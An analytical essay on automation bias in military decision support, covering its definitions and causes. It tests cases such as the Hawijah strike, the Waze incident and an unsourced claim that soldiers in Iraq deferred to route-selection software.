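# Automation bias in military decisions and the Iraq route-selection case

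## What automation bias is and where soldiers meet it

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when the available evidence should have led a person to question it. Researchers first studied it mainly in aircraft cockpits, and later in hospitals, industrial plants and military command posts. In an invented example, a patrol leader must choose between two roads, and his software marks the northern one as safer. He drives up to it and finds the shops shut on a market day and freshly turned earth along the verge. If he carries on only because the software marked the road as safer, he is showing automation bias. He would make the opposite mistake, which can also get people killed, if he turned back whenever he disliked the look of a road, including the many times when the software was right.

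### Decision support systems

The patrol leader is using a decision support system, which is software that displays or analyses information, or recommends an action, but leaves the decision to a person. This is close to the definition in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a 2024 report by Arthur Holland Michel for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of armed conflict. His civilian examples include car navigation and online shopping recommendations. Military systems support decisions that take weeks, such as a planned bombing campaign, and decisions that take seconds, such as whether to fire at an incoming missile.

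Such systems help with movement by showing which ground is impassable, finding the shortest route between two points, or marking the areas an enemy cannot see. They help with identification by comparing a radar or camera signature with those of known target types, or by flagging whatever departs from a normal pattern. Most air-defence systems contain an identification tool like this, because a small crew cannot scan the whole sky by eye.

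Strike planners use software to match weapons to targets and to predict a weapon's effects. One product is the collateral damage estimate, a calculated forecast of civilian harm from a planned strike. The estimate informs the decision to strike, and in many armed forces an estimate above a set threshold sends that decision to a more senior officer. Other tools propose candidate plans, known in the military as "courses of action", or compare them by the time, resources and likely losses each would involve. The ICRC report cites a 2003 experiment in which one such tool cut a planning process from 16 hours to 20 minutes. Time savings this large often give a commander good reason to rely on the software, and any account of over-reliance has to allow for that.

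### Rule-based and machine-learning tools

How well a user can foresee a tool's mistakes depends a good deal on how it was built. A rule-based tool applies rules that people wrote. Holland Michel's example is a program that computes an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. The same inputs always give the same answer, and a user who knows the formula can work out what it omits, such as a headwind. A machine-learning tool derives its own model from training examples. Holland Michel compares two versions of a missile warning system. The rule-based version checks an object's size, altitude, speed and trajectory against criteria that its designers set. The learned version measures how closely the object resembles the thousands or millions of missiles in its training data, using a model that may have millions of parameters that no one chose by hand.

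The ICRC report says learned models may give different outputs for the same input. That is true of designs with a random element, but many trained models always give the same output for the same input once their makers stop updating them. The larger problem, which the report also covers, is probably that models can fail when an input differs slightly from the training data. Even a change in how a sensor collects its data can cause this. One of the report's references concerns a US Air Force targeting tool that appeared to succeed 90 per cent of the time but actually succeeded closer to 25 per cent of the time.

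The difference between rule-based tools and learned models matters for automation bias because it affects how a user can catch errors. An officer can learn that a traditional damage estimate may not account for a car passing the target, and can then look for cars. A learned model seldom comes with a list of what it leaves out, so the officer has to rely on other warnings, such as a second sensor, a report from the ground, or the look of the road. Rule-based tools also fail in situations their designers did not foresee, and they become harder to maintain as rules are added, but it is easier to teach users how they fail.

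### The errors and their names

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, define automation bias as the tendency to over-rely on an automated system, and treat continued reliance despite contradictory evidence as its severe form. The ICRC, in its preface to Holland Michel's report, equates the term with over-trust. But trust is an attitude, and a soldier may doubt a tool and still follow it because his orders require it. Reliance is conduct, which is easier to observe, so the most workable definition is that people show automation bias when they follow or rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy and the other evidence warrant. For example, an intelligence officer shows automation bias if he keeps a man on a target list because the software ranks the man highly, even after a reliable witness has cleared him.

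Automation bias produces two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong machine recommendation, as when a missile crew fires at an aircraft that the console labels hostile, even though it is flying along a known civil air route. An omission error is failing to act on a problem because the machine gave no alert, as when a sentry hears a motor overhead but does nothing because the drone detector has not sounded.

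Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its failure rate warrants. A navigator is complacent if he stops comparing the ship's plotted position with the radar because the plot has been right for months. Researchers disagree about whether complacency and automation bias are separate or two aspects of the same thing, but keeping both words is useful because complacency can go on for years without causing a wrong decision, and so without appearing in any accident record.

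Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, in which people reject machine advice that is at least as good as the alternative. In the ICRC report's example, an operator ignores a correct warning that civilians may be near a target because earlier warnings were false. A single faulty output can cause this reaction, even when the system will very probably be right the next time. Kahn and colleagues also include a case involving the US Navy's AEGIS combat system, in which a bias against the automation led to harm.

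Calibrated trust lies between the two. It means relying on a system more or less depending on how accurate it is in the current situation. A convoy commander with calibrated trust accepts the route planner's advice on paved highways but sends a scout ahead after a flood. The situation matters because a tool that is right 95% of the time over a year may be nearly useless in the week after the enemy changes tactics.

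Holland Michel writes that people must be able to make the right decision whether the system is correct or incorrect. His best-known example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who disregarded a false warning of incoming missiles. Taken literally, this standard is too high, because somebody who could always tell a right output from a wrong one would hardly need the system. A fair standard is that people use the evidence they have.

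### Levels of automation

How far they can use it depends partly on the level of automation, meaning how much of a decision the machine takes over. Mary Cummings, an engineer who studies how people work with automated systems, reproduces the standard ten-level scale in her 2004 paper *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems*. The scale is based on 1978 work by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank. The right-hand column below applies each level to the patrol leader's two roads. The vehicle is self-driving from level 5 upwards.

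| Level | What the machine does | The patrol leader's case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | He works from a paper map |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | The screen shows every passable road |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen shows the best two |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen marks the northern road |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves | The vehicle sets off when he presses "accept" |
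| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The vehicle sets off in ten seconds unless he cancels |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The vehicle sets off and a message appears |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | He learns the route if he asks |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program so determines | He may or may not learn the route |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person | He is a passenger |

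Decision support sits mainly at levels 2 to 4. Level 5 requires a person's consent. At level 6 the system acts unless the operator objects, so a distracted operator can bring about an attack by doing nothing. From level 7 upwards the person no longer decides in advance, and the debate turns to autonomous weapons.

A tool's level on the scale does not determine how much judgement its user exercises. One level 4 tool might rank two roads by distance. Another might detect a target, estimate its role in the enemy's forces, simulate several attacks and recommend one of them. Both suggest a single option, but the second makes a series of judgements that several people used to make, and its user can do little except approve or refuse. The ICRC warns that such a person may become a "rubber stamp". Similarly, if an officer has only a few seconds for each recommendation, a level 4 tool works in practice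 much like a level 6 tool. The scale also barely covers tools that only supply information, such as maps, though a map that leaves out a school can distort every later step of the planning.

### When following a wrong machine is bias

To call a soldier's decision to follow a wrong recommendation biased, one has to show that evidence available to the soldier at the time should have changed it. The error alone does not show bias, because every tool fails sometimes, and anyone who relies on a good one will sometimes be wrong as a result.

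Invented figures show how the test works. Suppose exactly one of the two roads is mined, and the software picks the clear one 90 per cent of the time. Before the patrol leader looks up, the odds that the marked road is clear are 9 to 1. He then sees the turned earth on it. If he would see turned earth on 60 per cent of mined roads and 5 per cent of clear ones, the sign is twelve times as common where there are mines. Dividing 9 by 12 gives odds of 3 to 4, or a 43 per cent chance that the marked road is clear, so he should take the other one. If farmers in the district dig constantly, and he would see turned earth on 20 per cent of clear roads, the sign is only three times as common where there are mines. The odds are then 3 to 1 that the marked road is clear, and he is right to prefer it, although it will still be mined one time in four.

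The calculation assumes that the software has not already accounted for the turned earth, that its errors are unrelated to where farmers dig, and that he must pick a road now. If he can wait an hour for engineers to clear the verge, a one-in-four chance of mines is ample reason to wait, and his mistake would be not checking.

Of two airstrikes that Holland Michel describes, only the first is an example of automation bias. In June 2015 a strike on a bomb factory in Hawijah, Iraq, killed 70 civilians. The collateral damage estimate was low because the model did not account for secondary explosions, which occur when a strike sets off material at the target. But the planners knew that the building was a factory for vehicle bombs, and a military official said during the investigation that this knowledge made it unreasonable to assume the estimate was accurate. In March 2017 a strike in Mosul also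 set off a secondary explosion that the estimate had not covered, and 105 civilians died. The analysts there did not know that the building might contain explosives. They had no information that contradicted the estimate on that point, so relying on it was not automation bias, though the strike may be open to criticism on other grounds because they knew civilians were present.

Even Hawijah leaves some doubt about whether automation bias was the cause. Contrary evidence was available, but officers may accept an estimate they don't much believe because the procedure treats it as sufficient. That is a fault in the organisation as much as in anyone's judgement, and it would need a different remedy.

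A fact that investigators later find in a log was not "available" in any useful sense to an operator who had eight seconds and would have had to open three menus to see it. The ICRC makes a related point that users of complex machine-learning tools may be willing to examine an output but unable to. In those cases, the fault lies with the people who designed, tested or fielded the tool. Likewise, an officer who overrules advice that later proves good has shown algorithm aversion only if, given what was known at the time, the advice was at least as good as the alternative.

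### What each kind of evidence can show

Psychological theory explains why people might defer to machines and predicts when they will, but it does not establish how often soldiers do. Field accounts, such as those of route-planning tools in Iraq, show what units did in real danger. However, witnesses seldom record how accurate the software was or what else the unit knew, and both are needed to test for automation bias.

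Controlled experiments are the best way to identify automation bias, because the experimenter sets both the tool's accuracy and the contrary evidence in advance. A common measure is the switching rate, the share of trials in which a person changes an initial answer after receiving advice. Researchers have to compare switches towards good advice with switches towards bad advice, because a high overall rate could simply mean that people are switching to correct answers. A limitation of these experiments is that participants are not in danger.

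Accident investigators can sometimes reconstruct, minute by minute, what an operator saw on the console. But they investigate disasters, so their files leave out the times when a crew was right to follow the same system. Press reports on targeting software in current wars describe practices that armed forces keep secret, and they often rely on anonymous sources that outsiders cannot easily check. As of 2024, Holland Michel found relatively few studies of how people use machine-learning decision support, and even fewer in military settings. Much of what anyone can say about the newest tools is therefore inferred from older ones.

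## Why people defer to a machine under military conditions

Psychologists have proposed several reasons why people follow a machine when they should question it. Nearly all the evidence comes from pilots, doctors and students. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed 74 studies from several fields, with a focus on health care. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) screened 890 papers and kept 40, all on tasks where people could have checked the machine's output or done the work by hand. Applying these findings to soldiers is partly guesswork, because doctors don't face an enemy who is trying to make the software fail.

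### Saving mental effort

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who did much of the early research on automation bias in cockpits, explained it as a way of saving mental effort. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on hiring software, quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues in which machine cues become a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The heuristic, or rule of thumb, is roughly that the machine is usually right. A soldier who follows it doesn't have to look for other evidence or weigh it against the machine's output. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in medicine, quotes Skitka and colleagues' argument that automated cues seem to make people less likely to do either.

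If Lyell and Coiera are right, people will defer more when an output is harder to check. Their review rated each task for "verification complexity", roughly the mental work needed to check the aid. They found automation bias even where people had only one task. Those tasks were hard to verify and typically involved diagnosis. A technician watching a gauge compares one number with one limit, whereas a doctor checking a proposed diagnosis has to redo much of the reasoning. Choosing a road is closer to the doctor's problem, because the soldier would have to go back through patrol reports, terrain and recent attacks to see whether the software had weighed them properly.

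Doing less work can also make people feel more certain. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes an experiment by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked through difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI system. With the system, they reported less mental burden and more confidence, even on cases where they changed a correct answer to a wrong one. If soldiers react the same way, an officer's added confidence after consulting a system is weak evidence that the decision is right.

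The effort account is probably the best supported of the proposed causes, but the support is mostly indirect. Lyell and Coiera compared tasks from different studies, which differed in many ways besides how hard they were to check. Few of those studies tested whether bias errors were significantly more common than in a control group. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) tested complexity more directly. Participants prescribed drugs with software that missed some errors and raised some false alerts. They made both omission and commission errors, but no more of them on complex tasks than on simple ones. This result may be compatible with the effort account, since a more complex prescribing task isn't necessarily harder to check, but it is evidence against assuming that difficult missions in general produce more bias.

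### Divided attention

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed research on both failings and argued that the two overlap because both depend chiefly on how people distribute their attention. When manual tasks compete with an automated one for limited attention, people tend to favour the manual tasks, which stop if neglected, while the automated task appears to run itself. They look at the automated display less often and miss failures that occur between glances. They may also look at an instrument that contradicts the machine without taking in what it shows.

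On this account, a vehicle commander who is talking on the radio and watching the roadside should catch fewer errors in his route display than he would with nothing else to do. Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice doesn't remove it. They also concluded that automation bias affects teams. Armed forces often rely on a second crew member as a safeguard, but two people who share a screen may each assume that the other is checking it.

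Other conditions make complacency worse. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch an imperfect system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks, and at the end of a shift. A sentry meets all three conditions in the last hour of a night watch while also minding the radio and using a drone detector that has worked for months.

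Attention is a weaker explanation for commission errors. Lyell and Coiera found automation bias in single-task settings, contradicting the prevailing view that it occurs only when people juggle tasks. In the prescribing experiment, interruptions did not change the number of bias errors. Divided attention probably explains why people miss failures while monitoring, and the effort of checking probably explains more of the bad recommendations they accept. Lyell and Coiera suggest that cognitive load, the total mental demand of the task, may be common to these cases.

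### Trust built by long runs of correct output

People also learn from a machine's record, and they should. Suppose a soldier has a new route aid and thinks its accuracy is equally likely to be 90 per cent or 60 per cent. The better aid would give ten correct answers in a row about 35 per cent of the time, and the worse one only 0.6 per cent of the time. After such a run, the odds are about 58 to 1 that he has the better aid. But he has learned only how accurate it is in the conditions in which the run occurred.

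An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues shows how far people will follow an aid after it has performed well. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent when the suggestion was wrong.

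These effects are large, but isolating the effect of the opening run would require a comparison group whose aid made mistakes from the start. The figures also compare bad advice with good advice rather than with no advice, so part of the gap is the benefit of a correct suggestion.

Lyell and Coiera's review reports more bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids of varying accuracy, and the prescribing study makes a similar point about highly accurate aids. This is probably because people check less when checking rarely finds an error. With an aid that is right 99 per cent of the time, a user who checks every output does 100 checks for each error he finds, and after a few weeks he will probably stop. An aid whose accuracy varies has bad spells, which remind him why he checks and keep him in practice at recognising failures.

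A more accurate aid can still lead to fewer mistakes, even though users check it less carefully. Suppose users miss 80 per cent of the errors made by an aid that is 99 per cent accurate, but only 30 per cent of those made by an aid that is 80 per cent accurate. Over 1,000 decisions, they will act on 8 errors with the first aid and 60 with the second. A commander should worry about an aid that has been accurate for a long time and then becomes much less so, because by then his staff have stopped checking it.

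Learned models can get worse in this way without any visible sign. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* warns that a usually reliable model may keep making confident predictions when its inputs no longer resemble its training data. In a war, the enemy has reason to cause this mismatch by moving bombs to whichever roads the aid favours.

### When the same habit becomes an error

An invented example shows how much such a change can matter. A route aid picks the safer of two roads 90 per cent of the time, and a soldier judging the ground unaided does so 75 per cent of the time. Before either picks, each road is equally likely to be the safer one, and the aid's errors are unrelated to the soldier's.

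If the aid is right 90 per cent of the time and the soldier 75 per cent, the odds are 9 to 1 in favour of the road the aid picks and 3 to 1 in favour of the road the soldier picks. When they pick different roads, dividing the aid's odds by the soldier's gives 9 to 3 in favour of the aid, so it is right in 75 per cent of disagreements. The soldier should follow it, even though it is wrong in one disagreement out of four and some of those mistakes will look foolish afterwards.

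Now suppose the enemy adapts and the aid's accuracy falls to 60 per cent, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. When the aid and the soldier disagree, the odds that the aid is right are 1.5 to 3, so if he keeps deferring he will take the worse road in two disagreements out of three. He can make this mistake without becoming lazier or more trusting, because he is still doing what was sensible a month earlier.

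The calculation changes again if the soldier's reading and the aid's rest on the same reports. An informant's false account of the northern road might go into both the software and the soldier's morning briefing, and could make both readings wrong. Over the table's 200 decisions, if the errors are unrelated, both readings are wrong 5 times when the aid is right 90 per cent of the time and 20 times when it is right 60 per cent of the time. For the rows with shared reports, the example assumes that these counts rise to 12 and 40.

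| Aid's accuracy | Evidence | Only the aid is right | Only the soldier is right | Share of disagreements in which the aid is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Independent | 45 | 15 | 75% |
| 60% | Independent | 30 | 60 | 33% |
| 90% | Shared reports | 38 | 8 | 83% |
| 60% | Shared reports | 10 | 40 | 20% |

When the soldier and the aid rely on the same reports, there is more reason to follow whichever is generally more accurate. The soldier's dissent counts for less against a good aid, because he adds little separate evidence, but his view deserves more weight against the degraded aid, because he reads the same material better. These results depend on the invented joint errors and could differ if the aid were worst at the kind of road the soldier knows best.

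Agreement between a soldier and a decision aid is less reassuring when they rely on shared reports. If the aid is 90 per cent accurate and the two use independent evidence, they agree on 140 of the 200 decisions and are wrong on 5 of those, or 3.6 per cent. If they use shared reports, they agree on 154 and are wrong on 12, or 7.8 per cent. A soldier who then treats the aid as a second opinion is partly counting the same evidence twice.

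He would struggle to notice the aid's decline. If it was right on 90 of its first 100 roads and then drops to 60 per cent, its overall record takes another 100 decisions to fall to 75 per cent, which is no better than his own. Even that assumes he always finds out which road was safer, and he learns little about one road from a quiet drive down the other. He might notice that he and the aid disagree more often, since the rate rises from 30 to 45 per cent if their evidence is independent. Over 20 decisions, however, that means nine disagreements instead of the expected six, and an aid that had not declined would produce nine or more about one time in nine. Unless somebody tells him that the enemy has changed tactics, or he sees signs of it himself, it is harsh to call his deference biased.

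Medical studies show a similar mixture of benefit and harm. Goddard and colleagues put the accuracy of most clinical decision aids at 80 to 90 per cent, and cite a study in which clinicians dropped their own correct decision for wrong advice in 6 per cent of cases. To judge the overall effect, one would also need to know how often the advice corrected a mistake. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes an experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for knee ligament tears on scans, and an AI system raised their accuracy from 87.2 to 96.4 per cent. The researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias. When an aid is good, a large share of the errors that remain will come from following it, even though it may have prevented many more.

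### Time pressure

Checking a machine's output takes time, so people are likely to defer to it more when they have less time. Goddard and colleagues list time constraint among the factors that influence automation bias, alongside workload, task complexity, trust and confidence. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cites Heudel and colleagues, who report that the bias is especially marked under time pressure, in ambiguous or rare cases, and where an interface encourages people to accept the output by default. Military work often combines these conditions. For example, a convoy may be running late on a road where mines are rare and the signs of them are ambiguous.

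This evidence is hard to interpret because time pressure also makes deference more reasonable. A soldier with no time to send for engineers can only choose between his own reading and the aid's, and if the aid is still right 90 per cent of the time, he should take the aid's. More agreement with the machine under time pressure therefore does not by itself show more bias. The targeting experiments can better separate bias from reasonable deference, because researchers control both the time available and the advice.

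Stress may have an effect beyond the lost minutes. Kahn and colleagues conclude from their case studies that organisations can reduce automation bias and still have accidents, especially when users are under stress. This is plausible, but case studies can't easily separate the effects of stress from those of the time shortage that usually comes with it.

### Outputs that confirm expectations

People may follow algorithmic advice mainly because it matches what they already believe, and disregard it when it doesn't. Some researchers call this selective adherence. It is a form of confirmation bias, the tendency of people to give too much weight to evidence that supports their beliefs and too little to the rest.

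Unlike the other causes, selective adherence predicts both kinds of mistake in the same person. An officer who expects an attack from the east will be too quick to accept a warning about the eastern road and too quick to dismiss an all-clear for it. A commander who looked only at how often his staff agreed with the software on average might see nothing wrong, because the two tendencies would partly cancel out.

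Deference to a machine that confirms an officer's view is hard to detect from behaviour alone, because he might have made the same choice without it. Researchers need to record what people expect before they see the output, and then compare how they treat welcome and unwelcome advice of equal quality. Even then, some preference for welcome advice is justified, because an output that matches a well-founded expectation is more likely to be correct than one that contradicts it, provided the two rest on separate evidence. In an intelligence staff they often don't, because the reports that shaped the officers' expectations may also have gone into the software.

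The idea is reasonable and fits much of what psychologists know about judgement, but the evidence for it here comes from general research on bias and from work on civilian decisions such as hiring. It is still unclear how strong the effect is among soldiers.

### Rank and procedure

All the causes so far concern what a person thinks or notices. But soldiers may also follow a machine they doubt, as the planners of the Hawijah strike perhaps did. If rank and procedure explain this, the same person looking at the same screen would be more likely to defer when a commander has endorsed the tool, or when every departure from it requires a written justification.

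In the worked example, the degraded aid is right in only a third of disagreements. Suppose the soldier knows this. If he takes the worse road, he expects one unit of blame for having followed the aid and four for having overruled it. Following the aid gives him a two-thirds chance of one unit, and overruling it gives him a one-third chance of four, so overruling it doubles his expected blame. He will therefore overrule the aid only when he is more than 80 per cent sure that it is wrong. His judgement of the roads is good, and better training in how the software fails would not change what he does.

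Kahn and colleagues give the organisational cause some support, arguing that automation bias and poor outcomes become more likely when an organisation's goals don't match its policies for using a system. They recommend revising those policies as the technology changes. A unit that wrote its rules for the 90 per cent aid, for instance, would need different ones at 60 per cent. But their evidence is three case studies, and it concerns policy in general. Rank has the least direct evidence of all the proposed causes, although it will seem plausible to people who have worked in a hierarchy.

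Telling people that they are responsible for a decision may not make them check a machine's advice much more. It might be expected to, since people who treat the machine as a moral buffer, a way of feeling less responsible for the result, should check less. *Check the box!*, an experiment on choosing job candidates, compared people told that they were responsible for the decision with people warned about system errors and with a control group. On one level of detailed information in the first task, the control group spent an average of 48 seconds, the responsible group 55 and the warned group 74. The differences between individuals within each group were about as large as these averages, so the figures are only suggestive. BrainFacts likewise reports that stressing users' responsibility for a hiring decision didn't help.

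These results give some reason to doubt that reminding an officer of his responsibility will make him check the software's output more. They are much weaker evidence about the effect of rank, because participants in a hiring experiment had no commanding officer and faced no inquiry if they disagreed with the software and were wrong.

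## The Iraq route-selection case and other field evidence on navigation aids

The Iraq route-selection case is a claim that soldiers in Iraq preferred routes chosen by software to their own judgement of the roads. If true, it would be unusually direct field evidence, because the soldiers choosing the route would also have driven it. However, the claim has no identified first-hand source, and it comes without a system name, a unit, a year, or any record of how often soldiers took the software's route or what happened when they did. Until somebody finds the original observation, the claim should not be used as evidence about automation bias.

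### The search for a source

Several works on automation bias use the Patriot air-defence missile system in the 2003 Iraq war as an example. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, a paper from Delft University of Technology, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) describe the war as a tragic illustration of the bias because the Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft. They cite Cummings's 2004 paper. Cummings used the same case in a later article, *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, which misdates the war to 2004. Stewart and Hinds (2023) also used the Patriot in *Algorithms of war*, a post on the ICRC's law and policy blog. None of these passages supports the claim about routes. Somebody may have merged the Patriot story with a general remark about navigation aids, but no document shows this.

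Walters writes in *Getting to the Objective* that US soldiers over-trust automated navigation and lose track of where they are. According to Walters, they use it to save mental effort, and if it fails they need time and attention to find themselves on the map again. Losing track of position is a different problem from choosing a bad route, since a driver can do either without the other. But a driver who has stopped watching the ground has less evidence with which to question the machine's route. Walters's claim is about soldiers' awareness of their position, so it can't replace the missing observation of how they chose roads in Iraq.

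A first-hand account may still exist, most likely in Army lessons-learned reports, theses by officers who served in Iraq, or human-factors papers on particular systems. It would be valuable because evidence of this kind is scarce. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a study of automation bias at the US Military Academy, describes the existing evidence on how militaries interact with AI as limited.

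### What a useful account would have to record

Even a reliable report that soldiers preferred the software's routes would not show that they were biased. A soldier who is right less often than his route aid should usually follow it (see the worked example in the previous section). The software might also have contained neighbouring units' attack reports, which the soldier had never seen. To find bias, an observer would need to know what the soldier would have chosen alone, what the software advised, and what evidence the soldier had against that advice. The observer would also want to know what would have happened on each road, which is difficult to establish when a convoy drives only one.

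A comparison group would help greatly in judging how many errors the automation caused. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 1992 flight-simulator study by Mosier and others in which an automated checklist wrongly told pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Of the pilots who used it, 75 per cent shut down that engine, even though cockpit instruments contradicted the checklist. Among pilots with a traditional checklist, 25 per cent made the same mistake. Without the second figure, a reader might blame the automation for all of the errors, but a quarter of pilots would probably have shut down the wrong engine anyway.

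The equivalent for Iraq would be a comparison of two similar units on similar roads, one with the route software and one with paper maps and the same intelligence reports. No commander would set up such a trial during a war. But a similar comparison could arise by accident if one battalion received the software several months before its neighbour and both kept good logs. Laboratory studies such as *Leading the Convoy* avoid this difficulty by deliberately making human and automated route advice conflict.

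### What the fielded tools did

It also matters whether the software recommended a road. The ICRC report lists several kinds of tool that could affect a choice of route. A mapping system shows where things are, a route planner shows the ways a force can get from one point to another, and a predictive tool estimates how likely an event is. "Following the software" means something different for each. A soldier who avoids the road with the most marks on a map of past attacks is making his own judgement from the data, while a soldier who takes the road a planner marks as best is relying on the software for part of that judgement.

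Route planners also contain assumptions that the user may not see. The ICRC report's example is a planner that assumes shorter routes are better. A soldier can easily spot that assumption by looking at the map. But a planner that weighs distance against past attacks needs a rule for how many extra kilometres are worth driving to avoid one attack. Somebody has to choose that number, and the soldier in the vehicle probably doesn't know it.

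US forces certainly used Blue Force Tracker in Iraq. According to MIT Technology Review's *How Technology Failed in Iraq* (2004), each vehicle in the system broadcast its satellite-navigation position and an identity code. Commanders in Qatar watched the vehicles on a large plasma screen, and some commanders in the field had the display in their own vehicles. The system also carried text-only email, which became the main way to control units that had driven out of radio range. The article does not mention the system recommending roads.

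A user could still have misread the screen. At least 2,500 of the roughly 10,000 vehicles that crossed the border from Kuwait carried the tracker, so a stretch of road with no symbols on it might have been full of friendly trucks. A lack of friendly symbols also gave no information about the enemy. An officer who assumed a road was safe because the screen was empty, when a scout had just told him otherwise, would have made an omission error. The article reports no case of this.

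Choosing a road became more dangerous after the invasion, and by November 2004 roadside bombs aimed at passing vehicles were a leading cause of death among US soldiers in Iraq. The article lists some of the technology available against the insurgents, including tracking of suspicious vehicles, small drones, acoustic sensors that locate snipers, and jammers that block radio-controlled bombs. None of these is a tool for choosing routes, although the article notes that the actual strategies were secret.

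If the route claim has a factual basis, it may concern another system, such as Tactical Ground Reporting (TIGR), Command Post of the Future, Palantir's software, or a tool for predicting roadside bombs. But the claim mentions none of them, so linking it to the one that seems to fit best would make it look more precise than it is.

### How a record of past attacks can mislead

Uneven reporting is a problem for any tool that relies on records of past attacks. Patrols, for example, report bombs only on the roads they use. The ICRC report warns that software may show more threats in one area simply because people have collected more data there, and that users may mistake the number of threats on the screen for the actual level of danger.

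Suppose a unit uses two roads for six months, and a patrol is twice as likely to meet a bomb on the southern one. Most patrols take the northern road. With these invented figures, the record would on average look like this:

| Road | Patrols | Recorded attacks | Attacks per 100 patrols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern | 240 | 24 | 10 |
| Southern | 60 | 12 | 20 |

A map of these attacks makes the northern road look twice as dangerous as the southern one, although the southern road is twice as dangerous per patrol. If the unit trusts the map and swaps its patrols, sending 40 a month down the southern road and 10 down the northern, its expected attacks rise from 6 a month to 9. After two months the map will show 28 attacks in the south and 26 in the north, which will give the unit reason to switch back, but only after about six extra attacks. Dividing each road's attacks by its patrols would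 have prevented the mistake, provided that somebody had logged the uneventful patrols as carefully as the others.

Enemy adaptation is harder to fix. Suppose the software does divide attacks by patrols, correctly recommends the northern road, and the unit sends all 50 of its monthly patrols that way. The enemy notices and moves his bombs, making the risk 20 per cent in the north and 10 per cent in the south. After six more months the software will have recorded 84 attacks in 540 northern patrols, or 15.6 per cent. That figure will rise towards 20 per cent but, on average, never reach it. The southern figure stays at 20 per cent because nobody drives there to produce new reports, so the software will go on recommending the more dangerous road indefinitely.

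Soldiers who kept following the software's advice would not necessarily be showing automation bias. They would see about ten attacks a month where they had expected five, which is strong evidence that the northern road has become more dangerous. But they would have no new evidence about the southern road, whose last known risk was just as high. They would need a drone or a scout to check it again. If they could easily arrange that and didn't, because the software still recommended the northern road, they would be at fault. The designers would share the blame for building a tool that never suggests checking the road it has ruled out.

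Giving more weight to recent reports would help with the northern figure, but it can't supply reports that nobody has made. Stewart and Hinds make a similar point about predicting behaviour from historical trends, using the example of Kabul in August 2021, where older video would not have shown how the Taliban takeover and the evacuation had changed people's movements. The problem is worse for a route aid, because the enemy has a reason to change the pattern the aid relies on.

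### Applying the test to real events

Two documented events, one near Jerusalem and one in Iraq, give a better idea of what field evidence can establish. To judge them, it helps to use the distinction Jovchevski and colleagues draw between weak and strong automation bias. In weak automation bias, a person follows a machine without consulting readily accessible evidence against it. In strong automation bias, the person knows about that evidence and follows the machine anyway. Both kinds require that such evidence be available, and Jovchevski and colleagues also exclude mistakes caused by being given an unreasonable workload.

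The test can be easy to apply when the contrary evidence is a physical object. In 2013, Apple Maps directed drivers along a runway to reach the terminal at Fairbanks International Airport in Alaska. So many drivers followed the route, despite several signs and a gate, that the airport barricaded the access road. Some drivers may not have read the signs and others may have read and ignored them, so the cases could be weak or strong. But all of them had the signs and the gate in front of them, and these were much better evidence than the route on a phone.

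### The Waze incident

In 2016 two Israeli soldiers in non-combat roles drove into a refugee camp near Jerusalem while using Waze, a navigation app that draws on reports from its users. Residents attacked them with rocks and firebombs. According to a one-sentence account of the incident on the security news site OODA Loop, taken from another outlet, the Israeli army disciplined the soldiers' commanders.

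This looks like a commission error, since the soldiers apparently acted on a recommendation that was wrong for them. The ICRC report gives traffic jams, roadworks and speed cameras as examples of the information navigation software provides to drivers. A road through the camp might well be the quickest route for a local driver, and an app designed to find the quickest route would be working as intended if it suggested that road. But the soldiers needed a route that was safe for Israeli soldiers.

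Whether they were biased depends on details that the short account leaves out:

- whether they passed warning signs or a checkpoint
- whether the app displayed a warning of its own
- whether anybody had briefed them about the camp
- whether they were still on the app's route when they entered it

If the soldiers drove past a large warning sign because the app's route went straight on, that is strong automation bias. If they were on an unfamiliar road at night with no sign in view, it is not bias, though sending them out with only a civilian app may have been foolish. The action against their commanders suggests that the army saw a failure of supervision, but it fits either version because it doesn't show what the soldiers knew at the time.

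The incident also provides little evidence of how common the problem is. Soldiers who used Waze and arrived safely did not make the news, and nobody can calculate a rate without knowing how many there were. The incident does show that a navigation aid can lead soldiers into serious danger without any enemy interference with the software.

According to the ICRC report, some military officials have likened the command networks they hope to build to the navigation app Waze. Reports from thousands of drivers can give a better picture of traffic than any central office could, but an app like this has the most data on roads its users already drive. In a war, an army's own vehicles would supply many of the reports, so the network would probably have the least data on the roads where the enemy is strongest.

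### Objective Peach

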